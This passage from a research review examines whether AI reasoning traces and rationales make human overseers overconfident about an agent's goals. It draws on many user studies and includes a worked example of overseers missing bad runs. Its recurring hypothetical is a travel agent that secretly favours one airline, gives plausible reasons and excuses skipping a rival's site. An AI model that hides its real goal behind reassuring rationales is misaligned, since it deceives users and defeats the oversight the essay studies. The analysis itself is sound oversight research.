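Both kinds of reasoning text raised appeal by 0.45 standard deviations, and each further standard deviation of appeal was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. The product of the two is an indirect effect of about 0.067 (95% range 0.018 to 0.129). Trust also rose, but it didn't significantly predict overestimation once the analysis included appeal. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people overestimate themselves more because the interaction is fluent and pleasant than because they trust the AI.

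This conclusion depends on several assumptions. An effect of 0.067 standard deviations is only about a seventh of a problem out of ten. For full traces, a larger direct effect of 0.25 remained, which neither trust nor appeal explains. For summaries, there was little effect to explain, because people who read them overestimated their scores by only 0.22 of a problem more than people who saw only answers, and this difference wasn't significant.

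The researchers randomly assigned the reasoning text but not people's enjoyment of it, so believing they had done well may have led people to rate the chatbot as more exciting. Trust and appeal were also closely correlated (r = 0.65), which makes their effects hard to separate. When the analysis included trust alone, it found a small effect through trust. The result is a good reason to run an experiment that varies how pleasant the text is but not its content, but it doesn't show that enjoyment causes overconfidence.

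Participants' comments show that people used the same text in different ways. With full traces, 35% used the chatbot as their main source of answers and 21% compared its reasoning with their own. With summaries, the figures were 28% and 29%. One participant who read full traces said the model "guided me step by step" and made them more confident of choosing the right answer. Another complained that the responses were "so incredibly long", and a third asked the chatbot for something shorter.

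### Noticing bad reasoning

If people read rationales critically, a flawed one should make them more cautious. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people six factual questions each, along with a language model's answers and rationales. Half the rationales were sound and half contained a mistake. For example, the model correctly answered that Miami isn't on the American West Coast, but the flawed rationale was that Miami is in California and lies on the Atlantic, so it can't be on the West Coast.

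People accepted 94% of answers that came with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. They trusted the information less when the rationale was flawed. So they noticed mistakes to some extent, though many of them probably already knew relevant facts, such as where Miami is.

Sun and colleagues also ended some rationales with a sentence expressing strong certainty in the reasoning, some with a sentence expressing hesitation, and some with neither. People accepted 96% of answers after the certain sentence, 84% after the hesitant one and 91% after neither. Their confidence in these decisions was 5.96, 5.31 and 5.59 respectively on a seven-point scale. The researchers added each version equally often to sound and flawed rationales, so the sentence was no guide to the quality of the reasoning. Yet the gap between the certain and hesitant versions was larger than the gap between sound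 and flawed reasoning.

Everyone in the study could see a rationale, although one group had to press a button to reveal it. The experiment therefore can't support Sun and colleagues' claim that flawed rationales lowered trust more than having no rationale.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested harder cases. They showed each of 800 people a picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. People said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

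| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that trust was closely related to whether people agreed with the verdict. But the reasoning also affected trust, which fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or invented information. This effect seems to have depended on whether people noticed the flaw. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning.

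Missing steps were much harder to notice. About 60% of people didn't report them, though some of the removed steps may have been too obvious to mention, so these readers weren't necessarily careless. Models asked to find the same errors also did worst on missing steps. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six models, and missing steps were the most common fault there. The travel agent's sentence about price and layover also misleads by leaving something out. Park's participants could compare the reasoning with the picture and the description, but nothing the traveller sees shows that the agent favours airline A.

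Confident wording also made people report errors less often, 40.5% of the time compared with 47% for neutral wording and 50% for hedged wording. Their trust hardly changed. However, these averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so confident wording may have made people less willing to object to any reasoning, rather than worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. As in Sun's study, everybody saw some reasoning, so neither study shows whether having a rationale is better or worse than having none.

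### Explanations unrelated to the answer

Whether a rationale contains mistakes doesn't determine whether it is faithful. Testing the third part of the claim, which is about unfaithful rationales, therefore requires experiments that vary faithfulness. The two such experiments available here are older and don't test current reasoning traces.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) gave people explanations unrelated to the predictions they supposedly explained. Eighty people looked at ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries and guessed whether each had come first or last. They then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their guesses. There was no AI, and the researchers had generated the predictions so that half were wrong and many contradicted the person's guess.

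Half the participants also read an explanation of each prediction. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT to write as if this line had most influenced the prediction. The explanations sounded reasonable but sometimes showed signs of being made up. One included praise for the singer's "emotive delivery", although the supposed AI had received only the lyrics and basic facts such as the artist's name and country.

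People who read these explanations followed the AI less often and were more critical of its performance than people who read none, but they also reported trusting it more. If both findings are right, an unfaithful explanation can raise people's stated trust in an AI while making them less likely to follow it. A study that only asked people to rate their trust would miss the second effect.

The evidence for higher trust is weak, however, because only 31 of the 80 people completed the trust questionnaire. The two groups also differed by chance before anyone had seen a prediction. The people who would go on to read explanations had guessed 70% of the results correctly, against 63% for the others, so they had a better reason to ignore the AI. Nobody read a faithful explanation, so the study can't show whether people would have reacted differently to one.

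Manasi Sharma and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Why Would You Suggest That?* According to Palod and colleagues' summary, people who saw explanations in isolation rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as responses with genuine ones. An agent's users normally see explanations in isolation too. For example, a traveller reads one reason for one booking, with no faithful version to compare it with. The result supports the third part of the claim, but only for trust in responses. It doesn't show whether people would correctly identify the system's goal if asked.

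### Polished text and raw traces

Palod and colleagues asked people, after they judged each answer, whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached that answer. People said yes for 83% of one-sided justifications, 72% of arguments for and against, 64% of summaries and 56.5% of full traces.

People found the justification the most helpful text for understanding what R1 had done, even though a different model had written it without access to how R1 solved the problem. The trace was the only text R1 wrote while working on it. If people could tell which text came from the model's own working, we would expect nearly the opposite result.

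Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, likewise found that their 100 participants rated reasoning traces as the least interpretable kind of text they saw. The raw traces were again from DeepSeek R1. Two of the three authors also worked on the study by Palod and colleagues, so a replication by another group would be useful.

The example trace for the integral shows why people might struggle. In it, the model proposes a rule, expresses doubt about it, derives it again, and checks the answer several times after reaching it. The trace also includes a reminder about which file format to use. The one-sided justification goes directly from the problem to the answer in under 250 words.

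Polish alone may not explain why people felt they understood the model after reading some texts but not raw traces, because the texts also differed in other ways. The summaries were tidy and had the same word limit as the justifications, yet people found them much less helpful. A justification argues for the answer, while a summary reports what the trace contains, so people may value an argument for the answer as much as good presentation.

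The study by Fernandes and colleagues is also evidence against the idea that people simply prefer polished text. People rated full traces as slightly more useful than summaries, though the difference wasn't significant, and thought the full traces matched the final answers better. They found the chatbot equally appealing with either kind of text. The full traces here also came from a different model, so gpt-oss-20b may write more readable traces than R1.

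People can also prefer a format that helps them less. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, in six formats. All the final answers were right, but the researchers had planted a mistake in some of the solutions. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they more often reported errors in sound reasoning, and they sometimes had high trust but little willingness to check. Since the plain format was still fairly tidy, this doesn't show that raw traces would have worked even better.

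In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted 87% of answers when they said the full trace had helped them understand how the model got there, and 36% when they said it hadn't. But their judgments were right less often when they found the trace helpful (56% of the time, compared with 67%), so feeling that they understood was a poor guide to whether the model was right. It is less clear whether that feeling led people to accept the answers. They said whether the trace had helped only after judging the answer, and someone who has just accepted an answer may be inclined to say that the reasoning made sense.

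The group that saw only answers never rated how well they understood the model's reasoning. The study therefore shows that some texts produce a stronger feeling of understanding than others, but not that any of them produces a stronger feeling than no text. Showing that traces make people more confident would require a comparison with no text. The ranking still matters because most commercial products show people summaries and justifications rather than full traces. The travel agent's sentence about price and layover is short and argues for the booking, so it most resembles the text that people found most helpful.

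### From trusting an answer to knowing a goal

People can trust an answer without having any view of the goal behind it. The traveller might accept a flight because the price and times suit her, without wondering what the agent favours. She might also accept it knowing that the agent favours airline A. So if a rationale makes her more likely to accept the booking, we can't conclude that it has made her more confident that she knows the agent's goal. Palod and colleagues did ask about understanding, but their question was about how a model reached one answer. Someone can follow every step of a calculation without learning anything about what the system tends to favour in other situations.

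Reasoning traces can also help people judge a model's answers in a way that doesn't work for judging its goals. A valid derivation is good evidence that an exam answer is right, even if the model reached the answer another way. If the answer is wrong, the trace will often contain a mistake that a careful reader may find. So even an unfaithful trace can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which might partly explain why discrimination seemed to improve when people read R1's traces.

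By contrast, even a flawless argument for a booking is poor evidence about the agent's goal, because an agent that favours airline A could often make the same argument. So if exam traces make people more accurate, that is little reason to expect rationales to make them more accurate about an agent's goals.

Arguments for and against would face the same difficulty. A model can look for a real error in a solution to an integral, but a model given only an ordinary booking and its rationale has no specific evidence that the agent favours airline A. A warning that the agent might have a commercial motive would apply just as well to an honest agent. It would probably make people more suspicious of both honest and biased agents, changing their response criterion without making them better at telling the two apart. The warning might still lead a traveller who had never considered a commercial motive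 to compare prices.

The effects of tone and presentation seem more likely to carry over to beliefs about an agent's goals, because they don't depend on whether the text contains useful evidence. A sentence expressing certainty made people more willing to accept factual answers, and "I chose this flight with your priorities in mind" might have a similar effect on beliefs about an agent's goal, though no study here tested that. People may also be more inclined to distrust a travel company's motives than to doubt a chatbot's math, so a reassuring rationale might raise their confidence less than these experiments suggest.

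## Why does fluent reasoning text feel like knowledge of the agent?

Several things may make a traveller feel that she understands her agent after reading one sentence about price and layover. She may overrate her grasp of how things work in general, a habit that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. She may mistake the ease of reading the sentence for understanding. She may take the sentence as a report of a motive, as she would a friend's reason. If she reads a longer trace, she may piece together an inaccurate account of how the agent decided. More than one of these explanations could be true. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on zippers, loans and school maths, in which participants didn't have to identify an agent's goal.

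### Thinking we know how things work

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants learned to use a seven-point scale, rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

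People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This may be because it's easy to tell whether we can name a capital, but hard to say what a complete explanation of a zipper would include. People may also think they understand a device because they can name its parts or know what it does. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar mistake in learners, who assume that understanding what they can observe means understanding the mechanism behind it. The traveller can name two factors in her agent's decision, fare and layover, without knowing how much each counts or whether there are others.

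It isn't clear how strongly the illusion applies to goals. "It balances price and layover" sounds more like a fact or a plot than the workings of a zipper, so people might judge their knowledge of it fairly well. But to know the agent's goal, the traveller would need to know what it would do if airline A raised its fares, which is closer to knowing a mechanism. She can agree that she understands the goal without thinking about such cases.

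When people rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something, they may have become more modest in general rather than found a particular gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which trying to explain one thing made people report knowing less about others. For example, they felt they knew less about how snow forms after trying to explain a zipper. People also tend to give lower ratings the second time they answer a subjective question, so experiments of this kind need a comparison group that rates twice without explaining anything.

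Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who had seen explanations of an AI system. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with the AI's estimate of the risk of default. In a coloured table, red cells marked facts about the borrower that raised the estimate and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. After exploring the table, participants described in writing how the AI made its predictions. They then answered eight questions about what it would predict for new borrowers, and saw how many they had got right. Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 did it online by themselves. These are their average ratings of their own understanding, from 1 to 7:

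| Stage | With a moderator | Online, alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding, though by then these people had also spent longer with the system. They had rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, so the explanations accounted for only a small part of that feeling. Both groups did poorly on the eight-question test. People with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers and people online averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

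Only the moderated group closely followed Rozenblit and Keil's pattern, in which trying to explain something shows people how little they know. Online participants hardly changed their ratings after writing or after the test, and lowered them only when they saw their results, perhaps because they had expected better scores. They also spent less time writing, an average of 6.7 minutes compared with the moderated group's 10.9, so they may not have tried hard enough to notice what they didn't know. Neither group read prose explanations, and the questions were about how the AI scored loans.

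*Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025) used AI-written explanations, but of subjects such as how zippers work. The study divided 102 university students into three groups. One group put questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned explanations the researchers had generated in advance. The second read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and the third read nothing. The students rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and then rated what they had written.

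Ratings fell the most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among students who read the same texts on a screen and 0.90 points more than among those who read nothing. However, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the chatbot group also wrote less accurate explanations than the group that read the texts directly. Their ratings may have fallen further partly because their explanations were worse, not only because they had been too confident beforehand.

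*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things they can easily look up with a search engine or an AI. A traveller who can ask her agent for its reasons at any time might feel that she already knows them.

### Text that is easy to read

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Readers who find a text easy may conclude that they understand what it describes. Chromik and colleagues warn of an "easiness effect" when simple explanations accompany complicated AI behaviour. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports a similar suggestion from researchers that fluent, instant explanations might mislead people. PsyPost treats this as a case of the illusion of explanatory depth, but people can have that illusion without reading anything, as when they overrate their knowledge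 of zippers. An effect of fluency should appear only when there is something to read, and it should be stronger when the text reads smoothly.

Some earlier results fit this idea. In the Ms. Pacman study, people rated the plain-English descriptions higher than the technical reward forecasts, but identified goals better with the forecasts. In the study of exam answers, people found tidy justifications helpful more often than raw traces. But the texts in both studies also differed in content, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from ease of reading. Fernandes and colleagues linked an appealing chatbot to overestimated scores, but appeal isn't the same as ease of reading.

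The chatbot experiment is evidence that fluency isn't the whole explanation. Two of its groups read identical texts, so ease of reading can't explain why ratings fell further in one than in the other. Ease of reading might explain why ratings fell further among students who read the texts on a screen than among those who read nothing. But that difference was only about 0.36 points, and the other comparisons had standard errors of about 0.25, so it could easily be due to chance.

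A better test would give people the same reason in smooth and awkward wording. The awkward version of "I chose this flight for its price and short layover" could be a long sentence with several subordinate clauses. If people felt surer of the agent's goal after reading the smooth version but were no better at identifying it, fluency would be a good explanation for their added confidence.

### Taking a reason as a motive

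When a friend says that she chose a flight for its short layover, we usually believe her. She made the choice, she has little reason to mislead us, and we would notice if she kept booking flights with long layovers. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) suggest that readers are tempted to apply the rules of ordinary conversation to a model's reasoning, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

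Sarkar (2024) argues that language models' "explanations" aren't really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process behind the output. He thinks the illusion that they do can cause significant harm. This is a useful warning, but the text can still reveal something about the process, since hints that changed a reasoning model's answer sometimes appear in its reasoning text.

People also seem inclined to explain manufactured things by their purpose. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, this tendency appears early in childhood and persists in adulthood. It works well for a can opener, but it can mislead a traveller who uses a booking agent. The agent is supposed to find her good flights, and if she explains its choices by that purpose, she will assume it is serving her even when it favours airline A. Its stated reason would then confirm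 that assumption.

The people who found another model's justification helpful for understanding DeepSeek R1 may have taken it as R1's own account, as we would if a person gave us a reason, or they may just have found it clear. The chatbot experiment is similarly ambiguous. Getting an answer in conversation had a different effect from reading it on a screen, but the students were learning about zippers and had no reason to think about the chatbot's motives.

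An experimenter could separate this cause from fluency by keeping the wording the same and changing what people know about its source. Half of the participants could learn that a separate program wrote the agent's reason without access to how the agent chose the flight. If their confidence about the agent's goal fell, they had probably been treating the sentence as the agent's report of its own motive.

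### Words that express doubt or certainty

In conversation, "Wait, let me check that" usually means that the speaker has doubts. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied whether such wording is as informative in a reasoning trace. A language model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and its scores agreed well with people's ratings. The researchers compared this score, $D$, with an estimate of the model's internal confidence, $C$:

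$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

A reasoning step scores 1 when the certainty its wording conveys matches the model's internal confidence, and 0.7 when the wording conveys 0.9 certainty but the internal confidence is 0.6.

There is no agreed way to measure a model's internal confidence, so Gani and colleagues used three estimates. The first was based on how strongly the model favoured particular next words. The second combined word probabilities with the model's internal activity and its confidence in earlier steps. For the third, the researchers had the model continue ten times from the same point and counted how often it wrote something consistent with the original step. Across individual steps, decisive wording correlated with these estimates at 0.45, 0.21 and 0.16, so it was some guide to internal confidence, but not a strong one.

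Training on reasoning traces made models sound more hesitant without a matching fall in internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, one Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while two estimates of its internal confidence rose slightly. A Qwen model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one estimate of its confidence hardly changed and the other fell from 0.91 to 0.82. Some of the "hmm" and "wait" in a trace may therefore be a style the model picked up in training.

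Gani and colleagues didn't test what readers believe, but an experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that people accept an answer more readily when its tone is confident. Hesitation might also reassure people, by making an agent seem careful. A traveller who reads a trace full of second thoughts about two flights may believe that the agent seriously considered both, even if it was always going to book airline A.

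### A story that the model didn't follow

Levy and colleagues tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They used 30 traces, in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solved the same 15 school maths problems. To check whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else that came before the later one, and had the model write the later one again. Let $T$ be the problem and all the text before the later sentence, $T_{-c}$ the same text without the earlier sentence $c$, and $M(T)$ the sentence that the model writes after $T$. Then $c$ counts as an influence if

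$$\text{meaning of } M(T_{-c}) \neq \text{meaning of } M(T).$$

The model always picked its most probable next word, so the difference couldn't be due to chance. Another language model judged how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions. Each question showed a reasoning trace up to a target sentence, with four of the earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target sentence if removed, and a hint showed how the changed sentence would begin. People chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a technical background did no better than others, nor did people who took longer over a question or expected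 to do well.

People often agreed on the wrong answer, seemingly because they saw the same story in the text. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the people chose the same sentence, which would almost never happen if they were guessing. These majority choices were correct on 10 of the 25 questions, or 40%, according to the paper's main text, though its abstract gives 42%.

One question was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to consider what it should find first. Another option was an earlier sentence that gave the same distance. It looks like the obvious source, but without it the model could still read the number in the problem. In another trace, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?" after a calculation.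 When the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see" from the beginning of the trace, the model went straight to the total cost instead.

As these examples show, someone could get most of the questions wrong and still see correctly that the model multiplied three by three by 60. If a fact appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, even though the model needs it. Deleting a stock phrase may change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem. The test is therefore better evidence about whether people can trace the influence of individual sentences than about whether they can follow the overall method.

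The results also depended on which model wrote the trace. People were right 37.8% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% with Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. Each model had only about 25 questions, so a different selection might have given quite different figures. The study shows that readers can agree on a mistaken story, but it didn't test whether reading the traces made them feel that they understood the model, or how much the story added to their confidence.

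Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, looked at influence on the final answer instead of on the next sentence. They measured the importance of a reasoning step $a$, written after text $s$, by its "advantage":

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that the model will reach the answer it eventually gave if it continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability once it has also written $a$. The researchers estimated these by having the model continue 50 times from each position. In one geometry solution, the model suggested that it might have made a mistake setting up the problem, and the probability didn't change. Later it suggested, in very similar words, that it might have misplaced a particular point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

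Steps that clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points were rare, at about 2% of all steps in the main test. Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could find these steps by reading the traces. The models did poorly without special training. Training helped a lot, but mainly when the final answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in wrong solutions, but only 8% to 16% were in right ones. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect judge would have scored only about 61% on wrong solutions and 72% on right ones.

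Du and colleagues caution that part of this difference may be spurious. Models often reached a wrong answer only in the last step, so a judge could do well just by choosing that step. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the idea that led to a correct solution. The judges were language models, and the traces came from small models solving maths problems. People might do better or worse.

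If the same difference held for agents, it would be hardest to see what mattered in a trace when nothing had visibly gone wrong. The traveller's booking is an example, because Airline A's flight is decent and the trace that led to it may contain no mistake.

A trace may also contain no step that mattered. Du and colleagues asked a model who was in the wrong in personal disputes. When they added a cue about the answer, the share of traces with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%, and the model's answer was often almost certain before it wrote anything. An agent that favours airline A could similarly compare fares and layovers at length without the comparison affecting which flight it books. A step with a low advantage can still be useful, though. The model may need to work something out, but no particular sentence gives it an advantage because it would have written an equivalent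 one anyway.

### Telling the causes apart

The table shows how an experimenter could test each cause with agents whose goals are known.

| Possible cause | What to change | What should happen if the cause matters | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Have people write down how the agent would choose in new cases | They feel less sure, even if they never read a rationale | Zippers and loan predictions |
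| Processing fluency | Give the same reason in smooth or awkward wording | The smooth version makes them feel surer | Ms. Pacman ratings, where the content also differed |
| Conventions of conversation | Tell some people that a separate program wrote the reason | They feel less sure, though the text is the same | The chatbot experiment, which was about general knowledge |
| A mistaken story in the trace | Mark the sentences that really influenced the choice | They feel less sure of a goal that depended on the wrong sentences | Links between sentences in school maths |

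Fluency is the only one of the four explanations with evidence from a study of agents' goals, and that evidence is indirect. Applying the other three to goals is an extrapolation. The illusion of explanatory depth has the most experiments behind it but is the least specific to AI, since people can have it about an agent that never explains itself. If it were the main cause, people who saw only the bookings would be nearly as overconfident as people who also read the reasons.

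An experimenter testing these causes would have to avoid giving people evidence about the agent's goal. For example, telling people that the agent earns a commission from airline A might make them less sure that it serves them. The commission would justify that doubt whether or not they had been reading the stated reason as a motive.

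## What goes wrong in oversight when confidence about the goal is unwarranted?

An overseer is a person, or a model standing in for one, who decides whether to approve, correct or stop an agent. The traveller is an overseer when she approves a booking, and so is a manager who reviews the candidates a hiring system recommends. Overseers rarely have time to check everything, so they often rely on what they believe about the agent's goal. If they feel sure but are wrong, they may skip the checks that would have revealed their mistake.

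### Four decisions that depend on the goal

The first decision is whether to approve a plan. Suppose the travel agent proposes to search for flights, compare prices and layovers, and book the best one. An agent that favours airline A could propose the same plan, because the plan doesn't define "best". A traveller who feels sure the agent shares her priorities will approve it without asking how the agent will choose. If the plan named the flight and listed the alternatives, she could check it without assuming anything about the agent's goal.

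She also has to decide whether to let a run continue. Suppose the agent skips airline B's website and says the page was slow to load. If she were unsure of the agent's goal, she might pause the run and look at the page herself. If she is already convinced that the agent serves her, she will probably accept this explanation and the next one too. The agent then keeps acting, so there is more to undo if she later finds she was wrong.

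People who teach robots have to decide when to stop correcting them. For example, someone might nudge a household robot's arm whenever it carries coffee too close to her laptop. If her nudges all happen to push the arm towards the wall, the robot will learn to stay near the wall. If it then says that it is keeping the coffee away from the laptop, she will probably stop correcting it, and she will notice the mistake only when she moves the laptop next to the wall. Stopping too early is especially harmful because the robot gets no more corrections to learn from.

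The last decision is whether to widen an agent's permissions. After twenty good bookings, each with a sensible reason, the traveller might let the agent spend up to $2,000 without asking her. If airline A had the best flight all twenty times, she has learned little about what the agent does when another airline is better. The new permission gives the agent more chances to act on a goal she hasn't tested, and she will no longer see each booking before she pays for it.

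An overseer can also be too sure that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, and needlessly stop useful work. The experiments below are relevant to approving plans and letting runs continue, but the argument about robots and permissions is based only on reasoning.

### A thousand runs

Rationales can make an overseer right more often and still make her miss more of the agents that serve the wrong goal. Suppose she oversees 1,000 runs, and in 50 of them the agent serves the wrong goal. She can approve a run or question it, and questioning always reveals the agent's goal. Without rationales, she questions 60% of the bad runs and 20% of the good ones. With rationales, she questions 40% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones. (These numbers are invented.)

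| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs questioned | 30 | 20 |
| Bad runs missed | 20 | 30 |
| Good runs questioned needlessly | 190 | 95 |
| Right decisions, out of 1,000 | 790 | 875 |
| Discrimination ($d'$) | 1.10 | 1.03 |

Her ability to tell good runs from bad barely changes, so the rationales have mainly made her more willing to approve. Because 95% of the runs are good, approving more runs raises the share of right decisions from 79% to 87.5%. But she also misses 50% more bad runs, and the runs she approves are slightly more likely to be bad (3.4%, up from 2.6%). A company that tracked only the share of right decisions would think the rationales were a great success.

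With the rationales, she avoids 95 needless queries but misses 10 more bad runs, so they do more harm than good if missing a bad run is more than 9.5 times as bad as making a needless query. That could easily be true for an agent that can delete files or move money, but perhaps not for one that sometimes picks a slightly worse flight.

The overseer could also have saved the time without rationales by asking fewer questions. With her original ability to tell good runs from bad, she would still catch about 21 of the 50 bad runs if she questioned only 10% of the good ones.

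### People who supervise an agent's plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking flights. The agent, which ran on the now very old GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or override each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was sound and three for which it was flawed, and asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

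About half of the participants couldn't edit the plans, so they all judged the same ones. On average across the published rates, these participants trusted 87% of both the sound plans and the flawed ones, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart.

Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, though. In the credit card task, the agent usually got the right result despite the flaw. The currency task is a clearer example of misplaced trust. Its plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the unedited plan never worked. But 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, depending on the group. To spot the problem, they had to remember a rule from the tutorial. They misjudged what the agent could do, and nobody in the study had to judge its goal.

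Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. In all four groups, about half of their judgements about plans were right. Editing helped a little with the currency plan, but it made some sound plans worse. For example, the agent set an alarm correctly 95% of the time when people could neither edit the plan nor step in later, but 75% of the time when they could edit the plan and still not step in. People who took part in planning were less confident about the plans than people who only watched, but no better at judging them, so making overseers less confident doesn't necessarily make them better at spotting problems.

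Involving people while the agent was acting was more useful. In one task, the agent often picked a travel itinerary that conflicted with the user's request. The trip was correct 22% to 23% of the time when people could override the agent's actions, compared with 3% to 6% when they couldn't. But most people still let the wrong itinerary through, and in every group most judgements about whether this task had gone well were wrong.

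He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people by looking plausible. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". They may be right, but every group saw a plan, so the study can't show how much the plans' text contributed. Plans also describe what an agent will do but only sometimes include its reasons.

### When the overseer knows something the agent doesn't

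Overseers may catch a problem by knowing something the agent doesn't mention. The traveller might know that airline A sponsors the booking site, or that a friend flew the same route last week for half the price. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people use such knowledge less when they can see an AI's reasoning.

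In their experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. In the first 20 rounds, both the person and the AI had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, people could also see a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other two ratings. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. One group saw only the recommendations, while the others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

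| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, given the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, given extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the extra information, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups relied on the AI less when they had information that it lacked. But people who saw reasoning kept more of their trust and gained less from the extra information. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

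"Crowds out" is a strong term for a loss of two or three points out of 18. Some of that loss may reflect a better start, since seeing the reasoning had slightly improved people's accuracy in the first 20 rounds, leaving them less room to improve. The agreement rates also combine the AI's right and wrong recommendations, so we can't tell from them whether people became worse at judging which to follow.

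Even so, it is worrying that the reasoning had any effect in the second half, because it didn't cover personality fit and so gave people no reason to discount what they knew. A sentence about price and layover likewise doesn't address a traveller's worry about sponsorship. If she gives that worry less weight after reading the sentence, she may be setting aside her only evidence about the agent's goal. However, the experiment tested single hiring decisions, and participants didn't have to work out what the AI was trying to achieve.

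### Models as overseers

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work, and there more text can have the opposite effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. The models also saw excerpts from customer reviews, and whenever a recommendation broke a criterion, at least one excerpt exposed the mistake. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same but varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work, from no account of any checking to a claim that it had verified the very criterion the restaurant failed to meet.

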